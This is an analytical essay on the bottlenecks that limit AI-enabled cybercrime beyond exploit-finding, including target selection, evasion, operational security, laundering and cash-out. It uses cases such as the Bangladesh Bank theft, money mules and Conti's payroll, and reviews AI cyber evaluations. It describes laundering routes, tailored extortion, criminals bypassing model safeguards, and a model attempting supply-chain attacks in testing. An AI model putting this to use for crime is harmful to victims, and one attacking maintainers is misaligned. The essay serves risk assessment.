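# What AI would need to commit cybercrime beyond finding exploits

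## What a cybercrime operation requires besides a way in

Cybercrime is crime that people commit through computers and networks, such as fraud, data theft and extortion. Most of it is done for money. Artificial intelligence has recently become very good at one part of it, finding faults in software. The AI systems that do this are language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text. Many now work as AI agents, pursuing a goal over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. Joshua Saxe, who founded the team at Meta that measured how well its models could hack, said in the ChinaTalk interview *Cyber Apocalypse Now* (2026) that within about eighteen months, models went from "basically a joke" to superhuman at finding bugs.

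Profiting from a cybercrime takes much more than breaking into a computer. In *Exploits don't cause cyberattacks* (2026), Saxe argues that a shortage of new software flaws does not hold most attackers back, because they already reach their goals with deceptive emails, reused passwords and publicly known flaws. Saxe also argues that using a new flaw against a real target takes more skill and equipment than running a fraud business with AI.

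A software flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that someone else can take advantage of. An exploit is a program or input that uses the flaw to make a system do what its owner did not allow. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker has no fix for yet, usually because it does not know about the flaw. Two British agencies, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the National Crime Agency (NCA), judged in a 2023 white paper, *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem*, that criminals have little need to develop zero-day exploits, because doing so is expensive and many devices lack fixes that have existed for months. AI has since weakened the first reason. The second still holds, although the white paper also names a gang, Cl0p, whose use of zero-days would explain a jump in its victims in 2023.

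### An invented case, from victim to spendable money

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment for the key. In an invented example, a gang extorts a ransom from Norvale Foods, a wholesaler with 300 employees that delivers chilled goods to shops. The attack chain is the sequence of steps the gang takes, from choosing Norvale to achieving its aim.

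The gang first comes across Norvale in a list of companies to which other criminals are selling access. Norvale stands out because its stock spoils within days and its published accounts show that it has cash. This is target selection, which means guessing who can pay and who will feel enough pressure to do so. The NCSC and NCA found that most ransomware incidents begin with criminals gathering access in bulk and filtering it afterwards. Some gangs also choose the threat to suit the victim's industry. They encrypt the systems of manufacturers and logistics firms, which cannot work without them, but steal data without encrypting anything at law firms and healthcare services, which fear exposure more.

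The gang then buys a sales clerk's working password for a few hundred dollars. This gives it initial access, the first foothold in a victim's systems. It could also have gained access through an exploit or social engineering, which means deceiving a person into handing over access, information or money. Saxe told ChinaTalk that social engineering accounts for at least a plurality of footholds.

A clerk's account holds almost nothing worth a ransom, so the gang has to be able to move through a network that no outsider has seen before, find where Norvale keeps its orders, invoices and backups, and gain administrator privileges. Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues (2025), in *Inside LockBit*, reconstructed the usual order of work at LockBit, one of the most prolific ransomware groups. After entry, its attackers secured lasting access, gained higher privileges, mapped files and machines, spread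 to other computers and copied data out before encrypting anything. Copying the data first lets them also threaten to publish it.

Norvale's security software and staff could notice any of this. Avoiding their notice during the attack is called evasion. A single alarm may cause the attacker to lose the foothold for good. Saxe said in the same interview that models could by then run a complete attack chain, but not very stealthily. Saxe thought that might change within a year.

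Operational security means keeping police, researchers and rival criminals from tracing the offender's identity, accounts and equipment, and it has to hold for years after the crime. Large gangs have done it badly. LockBit stored its members' passwords in readable form, and in May 2025 an intruder copied the database of its management panel and somebody published it. *Money Over Morals* (Gray, Cable and colleagues, 2023) traced many of Conti's salary payments to cryptocurrency exchanges that check their customers' identities. Both groups still made a lot of money, so such lapses need not make a crime unprofitable, but the consequences can come later. In February 2023 the United States and Britain sanctioned seven people linked to Conti by name.

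A cybercrime operation also needs logistics, the work of obtaining and managing the servers, accounts, identities, suppliers and people it depends on. Somebody has to rent servers, keep the site for stolen data running, buy tools and pay people. Conti's leaked chats contain 419 cryptocurrency addresses for salaries, which received $21.9 million, and 227 for reimbursing expenses, which received $3.8 million. Gray and colleagues conclude that the mundane running of infrastructure was the core of the work.

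On Monday morning Norvale's screens show a ransom note. Its managers restore what they can, hire a professional negotiator, say they can't afford the ransom and ask for proof that the key works. The gang must judge how much Norvale can pay, keep the threat credible and know when to settle. Much of this is routine. Castaño and colleagues analysed 51 leaked LockBit chats and found the same rhetorical stages recurring from victim to victim. But a script helps less when the facts are unusual. In LockBit's reported talks with Royal Mail, the attacker used the prospect of a data-protection fine as pressure. The attack was already public, as the NCSC and NCA point out, so paying would not necessarily have averted a fine.

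Norvale pays $60,000 in Bitcoin, a cryptocurrency whose transactions anyone can inspect on a public ledger. The last competence is cash-out, which means turning stolen access, data or funds into money the offender can spend. Here, the offender must do so without letting investigators connect the money to Norvale's payment. Criminals use services that split and mix funds, complicit exchanges, and money mules, people whose accounts or identities are used to move stolen money. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) summarises earlier research on online crime and finds a recurring pattern in which the means of starting attacks are cheap and plentiful, while the channels for turning them into money are scarce, face identity checks and expand slowly. In the trade in goods advertised by spam, a few banks handled the vast majority of purchases. Ransomware gangs can collect more easily because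 they take cryptocurrency instead of the card payments spammers relied on, but they still have to cash out. In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) found that posts about laundering on Dread, a large darknet forum, typically drew more replies than posts about any other stage of fraud, and they attribute this to the complexity of the work.

Few offenders have all eight competences, because criminals specialise and sell their services to one another. Google DeepMind's *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) examines the stages of real attacks for bottlenecks.

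### Skills, resources and relationships

Each competence combines up to three things. A skill is knowing how to do something. A resource is something the offender holds, such as money, servers or an account in a name they can use. A relationship is another person's willingness to deal with the offender.

| Competence | Skill | Resource | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target selection | judging who can and will pay | company data, lists of available access | sellers who offer good access early |
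| Initial access | finding flaws, deceiving staff | money to buy a password or exploit | access brokers |
| Movement through an unfamiliar network | reading a strange system, recovering from mistakes | suitable tools | little needed |
| Evasion | knowing what defenders watch for | tools that defenders do not recognise | sellers of disguised software |
| Operational security | discipline over years | identities and equipment with no link to the offender | partners who keep quiet |
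| Logistics | planning, bookkeeping, supervision | servers, accounts, wages | suppliers and hired people |
| Negotiation | reading the other side | a channel for talks, a site for leaks | a reputation for handing over the key |
| Cash-out | knowing the routes and their risks | accounts that pass identity checks | launderers and money mules |

A ransomware gang needs money and connections as well as technical skill. According to the NCSC and NCA, Conti's leader appears to have left in early 2022 with most of the money for wages. The NCA tied a wallet holding about $95 million to that leader. Conti's programmers and negotiators still had their skills, but the group told them to disband for a time because it could not pay them. Smaller gangs can buy ready-made ransomware cheaply (the code of one well-known strain went on sale for as little as $2,000), but they often lack the connections that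 the more profitable business models require.

A capable AI agent might acquire some of what it lacks by earning money and buying services on a criminal market, where payment can partly replace personal connections. But reasoning alone will not satisfy an exchange that requires a passport or persuade a launderer who deals only with long-standing contacts. These obstacles are greatest for an AI system acting by itself. A gang that adds a model to its existing business already has accounts and partners, and needs only skill from the model.

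### What "superhuman" describes

"Superhuman" describes performance on a task compared with people who do the same task. A pocket calculator is superhuman at long division, and an AI system can be superhuman at finding software flaws but poor at staying hidden or at judging a frightened manager's last offer in a ransom negotiation. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls such uneven capabilities "jagged". It noted in February 2026 that good results on tests where a model could read a program's source code did not reliably carry over to systems whose code the attacker cannot see.

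AI's weak spots can also disappear within months. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) found that AI as of April 2026 made attack skills much more widely available than 2025 models had, even to people without expertise.

Some of the unevenness comes from how developers train models. They first train a model to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in a passage. An algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make the correct continuation more likely. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the model has learned facts, programming languages and styles of argument, to the extent that people have written them down. Developers then use reinforcement learning. As Saxe explained to ChinaTalk, they run thousands of copies of a model on a set of tasks in parallel, see which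 copies succeed, adjust the parameters to make the behaviour behind the successes more common, and repeat this for weeks or months. The method works most readily with a verifiable reward, a training signal that a computer can check automatically, such as whether a test passed or the model retrieved a hidden string.

### Two illustrative calculations

Suppose that a gang can manage 10 entries a month, 8 intrusions (taking over the network after entry), 5 negotiations and 4 cash-outs. The figures are invented. Every completed crime has to pass through all four stages, so the slowest one sets the total:

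completed crimes per month = min(10, 8, 5, 4) = 4

Suppose an AI system now gives the gang all the flaws it can use, and entries rise to 100. The minimum of 100, 8, 5 and 4 is still 4, and 92 of the entries go unused. One more cash-out a month would help the gang more, because it would raise the total to 5.

Ransomware gangs claimed many more attacks in 2025 but took in roughly the same amount of money as the year before. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* (2026) gives figures from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency. The average price of access to a victim fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026, and the number of attacks that gangs claimed rose by 50% in 2025. Payments fell from $892 million in 2024 to about $820 million in 2025, and only 28% of victims paid, a record low. Chainalysis expects the 2025 total to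 reach about $900 million as it identifies more payments, which would be about the same as in 2024. These figures are only loose evidence that gangs were held back by what they need besides access, because the limit seems to have lain partly with the victims, who had become better at recovering and less willing to pay, and police action had scattered several large gangs.

Suppose that each crime takes 100 hours of work, 10 of them spent finding flaws. If AI makes that part instantaneous, a crime takes 90 hours, and the same people can commit about 11% more crimes. In general, removing a share *s* of the labour multiplies output by 1/(1 − *s*), the same reasoning that computer engineers know as Amdahl's law.

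The 10% is also invented, but one real payroll gives a sense of scale. Gray and colleagues reproduce a Conti manager's monthly budget of $146,294 for 81 people. It included $23,347 for 16 people in reverse engineering (taking programs apart to see how they work) and $12,500 for a research team of six. The budget has no line for finding flaws. If those 22 people had done nothing but look for flaws, their pay would have been about a quarter of the total, and replacing them with free, instant AI would have raised output per dollar by about 32%. That estimate is almost certainly too high, since reverse engineers do other work, and the budget covered only one part of Conti.

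Saxe told ChinaTalk that, as a rough guess, criminals might become three times as productive at breaking into networks. For completed crimes to triple through saved labour alone, AI would have to do two thirds of all the work, from choosing targets to cashing out.

The slowest-stage figure assumes that each stage has its own fixed crew, so idle exploit-writers cannot help launder money, while the labour-share figure assumes that workers can move freely to whatever needs doing. A real gang falls somewhere in between, since it can retrain some people and hire others.

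### Where the arithmetic stops holding

Both calculations measure the number of crimes, but criminals care about money. A gang with 100 entries can still complete only 4 crimes, but it can choose the 4 richest victims out of 100 instead of out of 10. This may already be happening. The Record reports that the median ransom payment rose from $12,738 in 2024 to $59,565 in 2025 as more gangs concentrated on larger victims. AI could also raise the value of each victim. According to *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025), attackers treat all vulnerable users alike because adapting an attack to a million different environments would cost too much, and language models could make that adaptation affordable.

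A gang can also choose a crime that avoids its slowest stage. Some groups now steal data and threaten to publish it without encrypting anything. Others break in and sell the access, leaving the buyer to negotiate and launder any ransom. But skipping stages usually reduces revenue. Chainalysis traced about $14 million to access brokers in 2025, under 2% of what it traced to ransomware gangs. The comparison is rough, since many gangs gain access without a broker, but it suggests that most of the money goes to those who complete the crime.

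The most serious limit is that AI may speed up the slow stage as well. *Criminal AI doesn't need super hackers* (McKee, 2026), an opinion piece by a research director at the security company Rapid7, describes most criminal operations as repetitive workflows, such as finding a target, inventing a pretext, sorting stolen files and keeping the victim talking. McKee thinks language models are very good at these tasks, which take time, patience and language skills. If so, AI could raise several of the capacities in the first calculation at once, and remove far more than a tenth of the labour in the second.

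How far this can go depends on the stage of the operation. *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Heelan, 2026) calls a task industrialised once an organisation's output depends only on how much computation it can pay for. One condition is that an agent can search for solutions without human help, in an environment where it can act and has suitable tools. Exploit-writing meets that condition because an agent can attack its own copy of a program repeatedly and learn from each failure. An agent dealing with Norvale's managers has only one attempt, because it cannot restart the conversation if it misjudges them. It could practise on simulated managers first, but the result would depend on how closely they resembled real ones.

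## Records of human cybercrime: where operations succeed and fail

Human criminals often get only one attempt too. In February 2016 hackers ordered transfers of $951 million from the account of Bangladesh's central bank at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They had prepared for more than a year and controlled the system that issued the bank's payment orders, yet less than a tenth of the money reached them. The United States later charged North Korean agents with the theft, according to Radio Free Asia's *US Charges Three North Korean Spies for Attempted Cybertheft of $1.3B Worldwide*.

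### The Bangladesh Bank theft, stage by stage

The hackers were researching banks in Bangladesh by October 2014. Early in 2015, they posed as a job applicant and sent Bangladesh Bank's employees a link to a malicious file presented as a CV. At least three of the bank's computers tried to download it. In May 2015, nine months before the theft, somebody opened accounts in the Philippines under invented names to receive the money.

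The bank's network was fairly easy to move around in. In a Reuters investigation, Das and Spicer reported that the bank had no firewall and used second-hand $10 switches to connect the computers linked to SWIFT, the messaging network through which banks send each other payment instructions. The hackers still made mistakes. In one attempt to log in to the SWIFT system, they used the name of a South American currency exchange that they were attacking at the same time. This had no consequences for them that week, but it later helped investigators connect the two attacks.

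Late on Thursday 4 February, just before the Bangladeshi weekend, the hackers sent 35 payment orders. The New York Fed rejected all 35 because they lacked the names of the correspondent banks, the intermediaries that had to pass the money on. The hackers corrected the format and sent the orders again the same day. Five went through automatically, transferring $101 million. Das and Spicer found that the orders were very different from Bangladesh Bank's usual ones. The bank had sent 285 in the previous eight months, none of them to an individual, while most of the new ones named individuals. But the New York Fed usually didn't check for odd patterns until a day later.

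Most of the other orders failed by chance. The orders for the Philippines gave the address of a bank branch on Jupiter Street, Manila, and Jupiter was also the name of a shipping company under American sanctions. Fortune (2016) reported that the New York Fed said it had blocked the remaining 30 orders for a sanctions review and only afterwards judged them potentially fraudulent. The four Philippine orders that had already gone through also contained the word "Jupiter".

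The fifth payment, $20 million for a foundation in Sri Lanka, failed because the hackers had written "fundation", an error a spell-checker might have caught. Eastern Eye's *How millions from the Bangladesh Bank heist disappeared* describes how the intermediary Deutsche Bank and a Sri Lankan bank queried the spelling and sent the money back. Bangladesh Bank honoured the Sri Lankan bankers at a ceremony in July 2025, according to Ada Derana's *Bangladesh Bank honours Sri Lankan bankers for foiling 2016 cyber heist* (2025).

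The other $81 million reached four accounts at Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation (RCBC) in Manila. Someone withdrew $22.7 million on the Friday. The hackers' malware had disabled the printer on which Bangladesh Bank received SWIFT messages, so its staff didn't see the New York Fed's questions until Saturday. They emailed an address in New York that nobody read at weekends. Their request to freeze the money reached RCBC on Monday, a public holiday in the Philippines. It was wrongly formatted and not marked urgent, and RCBC staff left it unread for most of Tuesday, while nearly $58 million left the accounts. When RCBC froze the accounts that evening, they held $68,305.

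| Point in the theft | Amount | What stopped the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered by the hackers | $951 million | |
| Paid out by the New York Fed | $101 million | sanctions review |
| Received in the Philippines | $81 million | a misspelt word |
| Still missing | about $63–67 million | partial recovery |

Most of the $81 million went through casinos, which Philippine anti-money-laundering law did not then cover. Eastern Eye puts the amount recovered at $18 million, while a later Bangladeshi account gives about $14 million. The final loss is still undetermined because Bangladesh Bank is suing RCBC. In April 2026, the judge in the New York Supreme Court case *Bangladesh Bank v Rizal Commercial Banking Corp* (2026) was deciding which documents to seal. Investigators in Dhaka had postponed filing their report on the theft a hundred times by November 2026, according to the news site bdnews24.com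 (2026).

About 89% of the money therefore stayed in New York after a successful intrusion. A source told Das and Spicer that this outcome was a "total fluke", so it is not evidence that payment controls are strong. The thieves' errors were mostly in text, in the format of a message and the spelling of a word, and a language model would probably have caught them. Their laundering worked well, but it depended on a bank branch that let people open accounts under false names and hand out tens of millions of dollars, which a model could not have provided by writing text.

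### Spam merchants and their banks

A single theft cannot show which stage of a criminal trade is hardest to replace, because that requires studying the whole trade. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) traced the whole trade behind spam email advertising medicines, imitation watches and pirated software.

The researchers collected nearly a billion links from spam between August and October 2010 and visited enough sites to account for more than 98% of the links. They used software to group web pages with similar content, then identified 45 sales programmes behind 69,002 web domains. In a sales programme, a central business supplied the shop, the goods and the payment handling, while independent spammers brought in customers for a commission, typically 30–50% of each sale.

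Then the researchers went shopping. They attempted 120 purchases using prepaid Visa cards, with a new card for every order, so that the issuer's records would identify the bank that collected the money. Banks authorised 76 of the orders and settled 56, and all but seven of those 56 arrived. Only 13 banks had handled the payments. Three of them served more than 95% of the goods that spam advertised. (The 95% is weighted by the amount of spam, not by sales, and assumes that each programme used the same bank for all its shops, which the test purchases largely confirmed.)

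A service that many spammers rely on is a bottleneck only if it is hard to replace. One company, NauNet, had registered almost 40% of the domains, but a spammer could buy another domain elsewhere for under a dollar. Replacing a bank took days or weeks of checks by the new bank, the card network and a payment processor, and few banks would knowingly take such customers. Levchenko and colleagues kept placing orders for another four months, during which many programmes changed banks, but mostly within the same small group. Only one new bank appeared. Someone in the trade later complained that Visa was "burning us with napalm" and that some programmes were lucky to get half their payments through.

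Suppliers of pills and watches, by contrast, seemed plentiful. So did servers.

### Stolen passwords and money mules

Spammers' customers paid willingly, but a thief with a stolen banking password has to move money that its owner will want back. Florêncio and Herley (2011) argued in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* that this makes the password one of the least valuable parts of the crime.

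The argument starts from Regulation E, an American rule that limits a consumer's liability for fraudulent electronic transfers to $50, though most banks refund the whole loss. If a password were enough to send money irreversibly and without a trace, any customer could move their savings to a hidden account of their own, report a theft and collect a refund. Banks would lose large sums this way, so they must be able to reverse transfers that need only a password, or at least trace where the money went.

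A money mule lets a thief keep stolen money even when the bank reverses the transfer. In Florêncio and Herley's example, a thief moves $9,000 from a victim's account to a mule, who thinks this is part of a real job. The mule keeps $900, then shows identification and signs to send the other $8,100 through a service such as Western Union. When the victim complains, the bank refunds the $9,000 and takes it back from the mule. The victim has lost nothing, the thief has $8,100 and the mule is $8,100 in debt. In effect, the thief has robbed the mule, and the stolen password served mainly to make the mule's job look real.

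Stealing slowly in small amounts does not help a thief much. Suppose a thief takes $10,000 in a thousand transfers of $10, each with an independent probability *p* of being noticed. The chance that none is noticed is (1 − *p*)^1000, which exceeds one half only if *p* is below about 0.07%.

Mules were also scarce compared with passwords. One network of infected computers yielded 8,310 banking passwords in ten days, a rate of about 303,000 a year. Most mules handle only one transfer, so emptying all those accounts would have taken nearly as many mules. Florêncio and Herley also quote a Cisco estimate that stolen credentials might outnumber the available mule capacity by 10,000 to 1. Their earlier paper, *Phishing and Money Mules*, called mule recruitment the bottleneck in online fraud.

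Florêncio and Herley found that sellers offered stolen credentials for at most about 5% of the money in the accounts, and infer that emptying the accounts is the valuable work. But these were asking prices, and they warn that nobody had published an observation of a single sale on those markets. The record of reversed payments is firmer. They list five thefts from small organisations, reported by the journalist Brian Krebs, and the figures add up to about $5 million stolen, of which banks blocked or recovered about $4million. These cases date from 2010 and 2011 and include only thefts that came to a journalist's attention.

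Florêncio and Herley compare the stolen passwords to a large lake and the mules to the narrow pipe that drains it, and suggest that reducing password theft might not reduce the harm. By the same reasoning, AI that steals more passwords would mostly add to the unused supply. But thieves recruit mules with invented job offers and urgent messages, so AI that writes persuasively might recruit more of them. Each mule's account would still be of little use once the bank froze it.

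### What cryptocurrency changed

A thief who takes money from a bank needs the transfer to be irreversible and hard to trace. Cryptocurrency lets anyone make irreversible transfers, because no bank can cancel a Bitcoin payment. In ransomware, the victim company also does much of the work that money mules used to do. It buys the cryptocurrency through a legitimate exchange, approves the payment and sends it.

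The second requirement is harder to meet on a public ledger. In the largest test so far, on 21 February 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion in the cryptocurrency ether from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea within a week. The hackers had tampered with the web page on which Bybit's managers approved transfers, so the managers gave away control of the wallet when they thought they were signing a routine payment. The theft relied on deception as much as intrusion, and the weak point was a supplier of wallet software.

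The hackers changed most of the ether into Bitcoin, largely through services that swap currencies without checking identities, and spread it over thousands of addresses. Bybit offered a reward to anyone who helped trace or freeze the money. In April 2025, after two months of public pursuit, its chief executive, Ben Zhou, said that about 69% was still traceable, about 28% had "gone dark" and just under 4% was frozen. The frozen share was far smaller than the four fifths that banks had recovered in Florêncio and Herley's five cases.

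That counts against any simple claim that cash-out stops large thefts. But the thieves still have to turn traceable coins into money they can spend, which means finding someone to accept coins that every major exchange is watching for, presumably at a discount. The public ledger does not record how much the thieves finally received. North Korea also has state protection and plenty of time, while a gang whose members want to spend their share has less of both.

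Professional launderers now serve many kinds of online crime. In May 2025 the US Treasury's financial crimes agency named Huione Group, a Cambodian conglomerate, as a primary money-laundering concern, and estimated that it had received at least $4 billion in criminal proceeds since August 2021. Cutting off such a business affects many gangs at once, just as losing one bank could affect several spam programmes. Holding cryptocurrency for years does not make it safe either. In October 2025 American prosecutors moved to confiscate about 127,000 bitcoin, then worth some $15 billion and already in government custody. They alleged that the coins were proceeds of fraud and money laundering by the chairman of Prince Group, another Cambodian conglomerate.

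Getting victims to pay may limit ransomware gangs today more than laundering does. Most victims refused to pay in 2025, according to the Chainalysis figures above, which left gangs nothing to launder from those attacks. By contrast, the main bottleneck was plainly cash-out for password thieves in 2011 and payment processing for spammers.

### Who does the work

Saxe told ChinaTalk that ransomware work is divided among different groups. One group builds the malicious software, and others buy or rent it. Access brokers specialise in getting footholds in networks, which they sell to groups that take over the whole network and demand the ransom. Those who rent the software, whom criminals usually call affiliates, commonly keep most of the ransom and pass a share to the makers. The makers may also run the site for stolen data and the channel for negotiations.

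Much of the cybercrime trade sells labour along with tools. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, trace this to hacking tools that were hard to use. Buyers needed help setting them up, so a secondary market in customer assistance grew, and sellers eventually found it more profitable to run the tools themselves and charge for the service. Hughes and colleagues argue that the criminal underground rarely invents new kinds of exploit. They also argue that one of the main barriers to its growth is the difficulty of automating the "boring" work of administration, customer management and cashing out, which police and infrastructure companies try to make harder.

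Running Conti, the ransomware gang whose payroll appeared above, involved a lot of boring work. A Ukrainian leaker published its internal chats in February 2022, after the gang declared support for Russia's invasion. Its managers recruited through ordinary job sites and told some candidates that they would be writing software for security testers. The manager's monthly budget comes to about $1,800 a person. Turnover was high, and managers spent much of their time replacing people, chasing tasks and arranging servers. Conti also paid for commercial databases of company information, which helped it judge before negotiations began how much a victim could afford.

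An AI agent does not get bored or resign, so it could take over much of this dull work. But Hughes and colleagues' account does not suggest that this would happen automatically, because part of the work is dealing with people who are trying to shut the business down. When a server provider cancels an account or an exchange asks for documents, somebody has to find a replacement.

Specialisation also creates a trust problem. A buyer of stolen access cannot sue if the password does not work, and Florêncio and Herley thought that the lack of enforceable contracts would keep criminal markets poor. Criminals have found partial substitutes. Forum administrators hold a buyer's money until the goods arrive, hear complaints and ban cheats. Sellers pay deposits and protect the reputation of names they have used for years. Payment providers sometimes keep sellers honest without meaning to. The spam shops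 in *Click Trajectories* generally delivered what people ordered, and Levchenko and colleagues note that customers would otherwise have disputed their card payments, endangering the shops' relations with their payment providers.

These arrangements fail when keeping one payment is worth more to a criminal than keeping a good reputation. In March 2024 the ransomware service ALPHV shut down after a payment of about $22 million that followed an attack on Change Healthcare, an American medical claims processor. An affiliate who took credit for the attack complained that ALPHV had kept the whole sum, but even an experienced criminal could do little about it.

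A newcomer, whether a person or an AI agent, is in a worse position because it has no track record and nobody to vouch for it. It has to pay in advance and expect some sellers to cheat it. A newcomer with money can absorb some of these losses, but it can get a ten-year history only by buying the name of someone who has one.

### Why failures at cash-out are easiest to see

All of these records come from crimes that somebody was able to observe, and this biases them in two directions.

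The records are biased towards careless offenders because they are more likely to be exposed. As a hypothetical example, suppose there are 50 careless gangs and 50 careful ones, and leaks or arrests expose 40% of the careless gangs and 4% of the careful ones. Researchers would then have records of 20 careless gangs and 2 careful ones, and might conclude that nearly all gangs store passwords in readable form and quarrel over wages. The best criminals are probably more competent than the record suggests.

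The less obvious bias is that crimes that fail early are less likely to reach court. No court hears about a malicious email that a company's filter deletes, but the Bangladesh theft, in which $81 million disappeared into casinos, led to senate hearings and a lawsuit that lasted for years. Investigators of that theft also found an intrusion with similar malware at a bank in the Philippines, which had led to no fraudulent transfers and which few people would otherwise have heard of. Court records therefore contain many operations that got in and then had trouble cashing out, and few that never got in, which makes cash-out look like more of a bottleneck than it may be.

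*Click Trajectories* is less affected by this, because Levchenko and colleagues started from spam rather than arrests. Their method worked because spammers have to advertise to strangers. Nobody can sample quiet intrusions or private ransom payments in the same way. The Bangladesh and Bybit thefts are documented in detail, but a state carried out both and could pay a team for months before seeing any return, so they are a poor guide to what an ordinary gang can manage.

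The historical record also reflects what crimes cost at the time. Crimes that were too expensive to be worth committing don't appear in it, even if they would be profitable at a lower cost.

### Extortion fitted to each victim

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, believe that tailored extortion is such a crime. Like *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, they argue that customised attacks used to cost too much, so attackers used generic methods such as ransomware instead. Attackers can encrypt files without understanding what is in them. An AI agent could search a victim's documents, images and recordings for whatever is most valuable or embarrassing, at little cost per victim.

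The economics are easy to set out. If a fraction *p* of victims pay an average of *V*, and each attempt costs *c*, the expected profit per attempt is

*pV* − *c*

Suppose, using invented figures, that tailoring the threat would raise *pV* by $100 but would require someone to read files for ten hours at $30 an hour. The gang would lose $200 per victim by tailoring. If an agent can read the same files for $5, tailoring earns $95 per victim, and the gang can profitably attack people it would once have ignored. Zhuo and colleagues add that an attacker with thousands of targets can tolerate mistakes, because even a low success rate is profitable when attempts are cheap.

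That last step works only if failures cost nothing beyond *c*. Many do cost more. A failed transfer can lead a bank to freeze a mule's account, and a clumsy intrusion can reveal servers that the gang is using against other victims. If each failure causes a further loss *L*, the expected profit becomes

*pV* − *c* − (1 − *p*)*L*

With *p* at 1%, *V* at $2,000 and *c* at $5, the first formula gives a profit of $15 per attempt. If each failure also loses the gang an average of $16 (*L*), attempts become slightly unprofitable. Cheap AI lowers *c* and may raise *V*, but it lowers *L* only if the agent is good at evasion and operational security, or if the gang can cheaply replace what it loses.

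Extortion has always been partly tailored to the victim. Conti studied its victims' finances, and the NCSC and NCA found that gangs chose their threats according to the victim's industry. When a victim was rich, it was already worth paying someone for a few days' work. The change that Zhuo and colleagues foresee would matter most for small businesses and private individuals, whose files criminals have not had time to read.

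Zhuo and colleagues make an argument about costs but do not measure how much more a victim would pay when the threat is personal. The difference could be large, since a person may care more about one photograph than about a whole disk of encrypted files. But a ransomware victim can restore files from a backup and check that the decryption key works, while nobody can check that a blackmailer has deleted a photograph. Making the threat more personal does not make the promise to delete the photograph more believable.

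## Tests of technical skill: from finding flaws to complete intrusions

To search a victim's files for something embarrassing, an AI agent would first have to get into the victim's network and stay there long enough to read the files. Researchers have tested these technical skills more than anything else a cybercrime requires, partly because a computer can check whether an agent got in.

### Finding and exploiting flaws in late 2026

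The AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* credits the model with finding thousands of serious vulnerabilities. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tested it on capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string called the flag. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

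OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed in September and was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" threshold on its scale of cyber capability. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the model got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test of exploit-writing, and found exploitable zero-days in browsers and operating systems by itself. Irregular, an outside tester, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model exploited several zero-days that OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had missed, including some in widely used software and mobile devices. Its successful runs also cost substantially less.

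A perfect score on a public test can mean the test has become too easy. The software company Anaconda reports results for an internal version of ExploitBench, built from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. GPT-6 Astra succeeded about 39% of the time, compared with 11% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and produced slightly more than half as much text.

Ordinary customers do not get all of this ability. The figures that Anaconda cites come from a restricted service, and OpenAI says that when testers tried to trick its models into giving forbidden cyber assistance, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the tests below measure what a model can do when nothing makes it refuse, which is the right measure for a criminal who has stolen a model, bypassed its safeguards or downloaded one that has none.

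### What a capture-the-flag task leaves out

Whoever sets a capture-the-flag task chooses the system, makes sure that it has a flaw and checks that someone can solve the task. The model therefore starts with information that a criminal would value, that the system has a way in. A gang looking at Norvale Foods does not know whether another week's work would find one or whether it should try a different wholesaler. The flag also makes it obvious when the task is finished, whereas the gang would have to work out which of Norvale's files would persuade the managers to pay.

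Mistakes cost nothing either, because the testers can reset the system. Suppose that an agent breaks in on 30% of attempts, and that the attempts are independent. With ten attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.7^10 ≈ 97%

If the first failure alerts the victim's staff and they close the way in, the chance stays at 30%. That matters less to a gang with hundreds of possible victims than to thieves who have spent a year preparing to rob one bank.

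Nobody is watching in these tests, so the model can try everything it knows as fast and as noisily as it likes.

AISI also uses such tasks to measure how fast models are improving. It estimates how long a human expert would need for each task, having timed experts on more than a third of them, and then finds the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* puts this length at 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length was doubling every 8 months, which is about a threefold increase per year. In February 2026, it estimated a doubling every 4.7 months, or about a sixfold increase per year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted.

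These results were achieved under a deliberately low limit of 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Mythos Preview still completed all six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, on every attempt. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, so AISI can no longer tell from this collection how much further the models could go. AISI also says that the tasks cover only some of the capabilities that real attacks need. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* similarly describes the progress as an improvement on specific, well-defined tasks.

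### Google DeepMind's test of the attack chain

In 2025, Google DeepMind made the first systematic attempt to cover the whole attack chain. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* starts from more than 12,000 real cases in which people tried to use AI in cyberattacks. The researchers used these cases and other attack records to choose seven typical attack chains: deceptive emails, malicious software such as ransomware, floods of traffic that make a service unusable, interception of communications, zero-day attacks and two common kinds of attack on websites.

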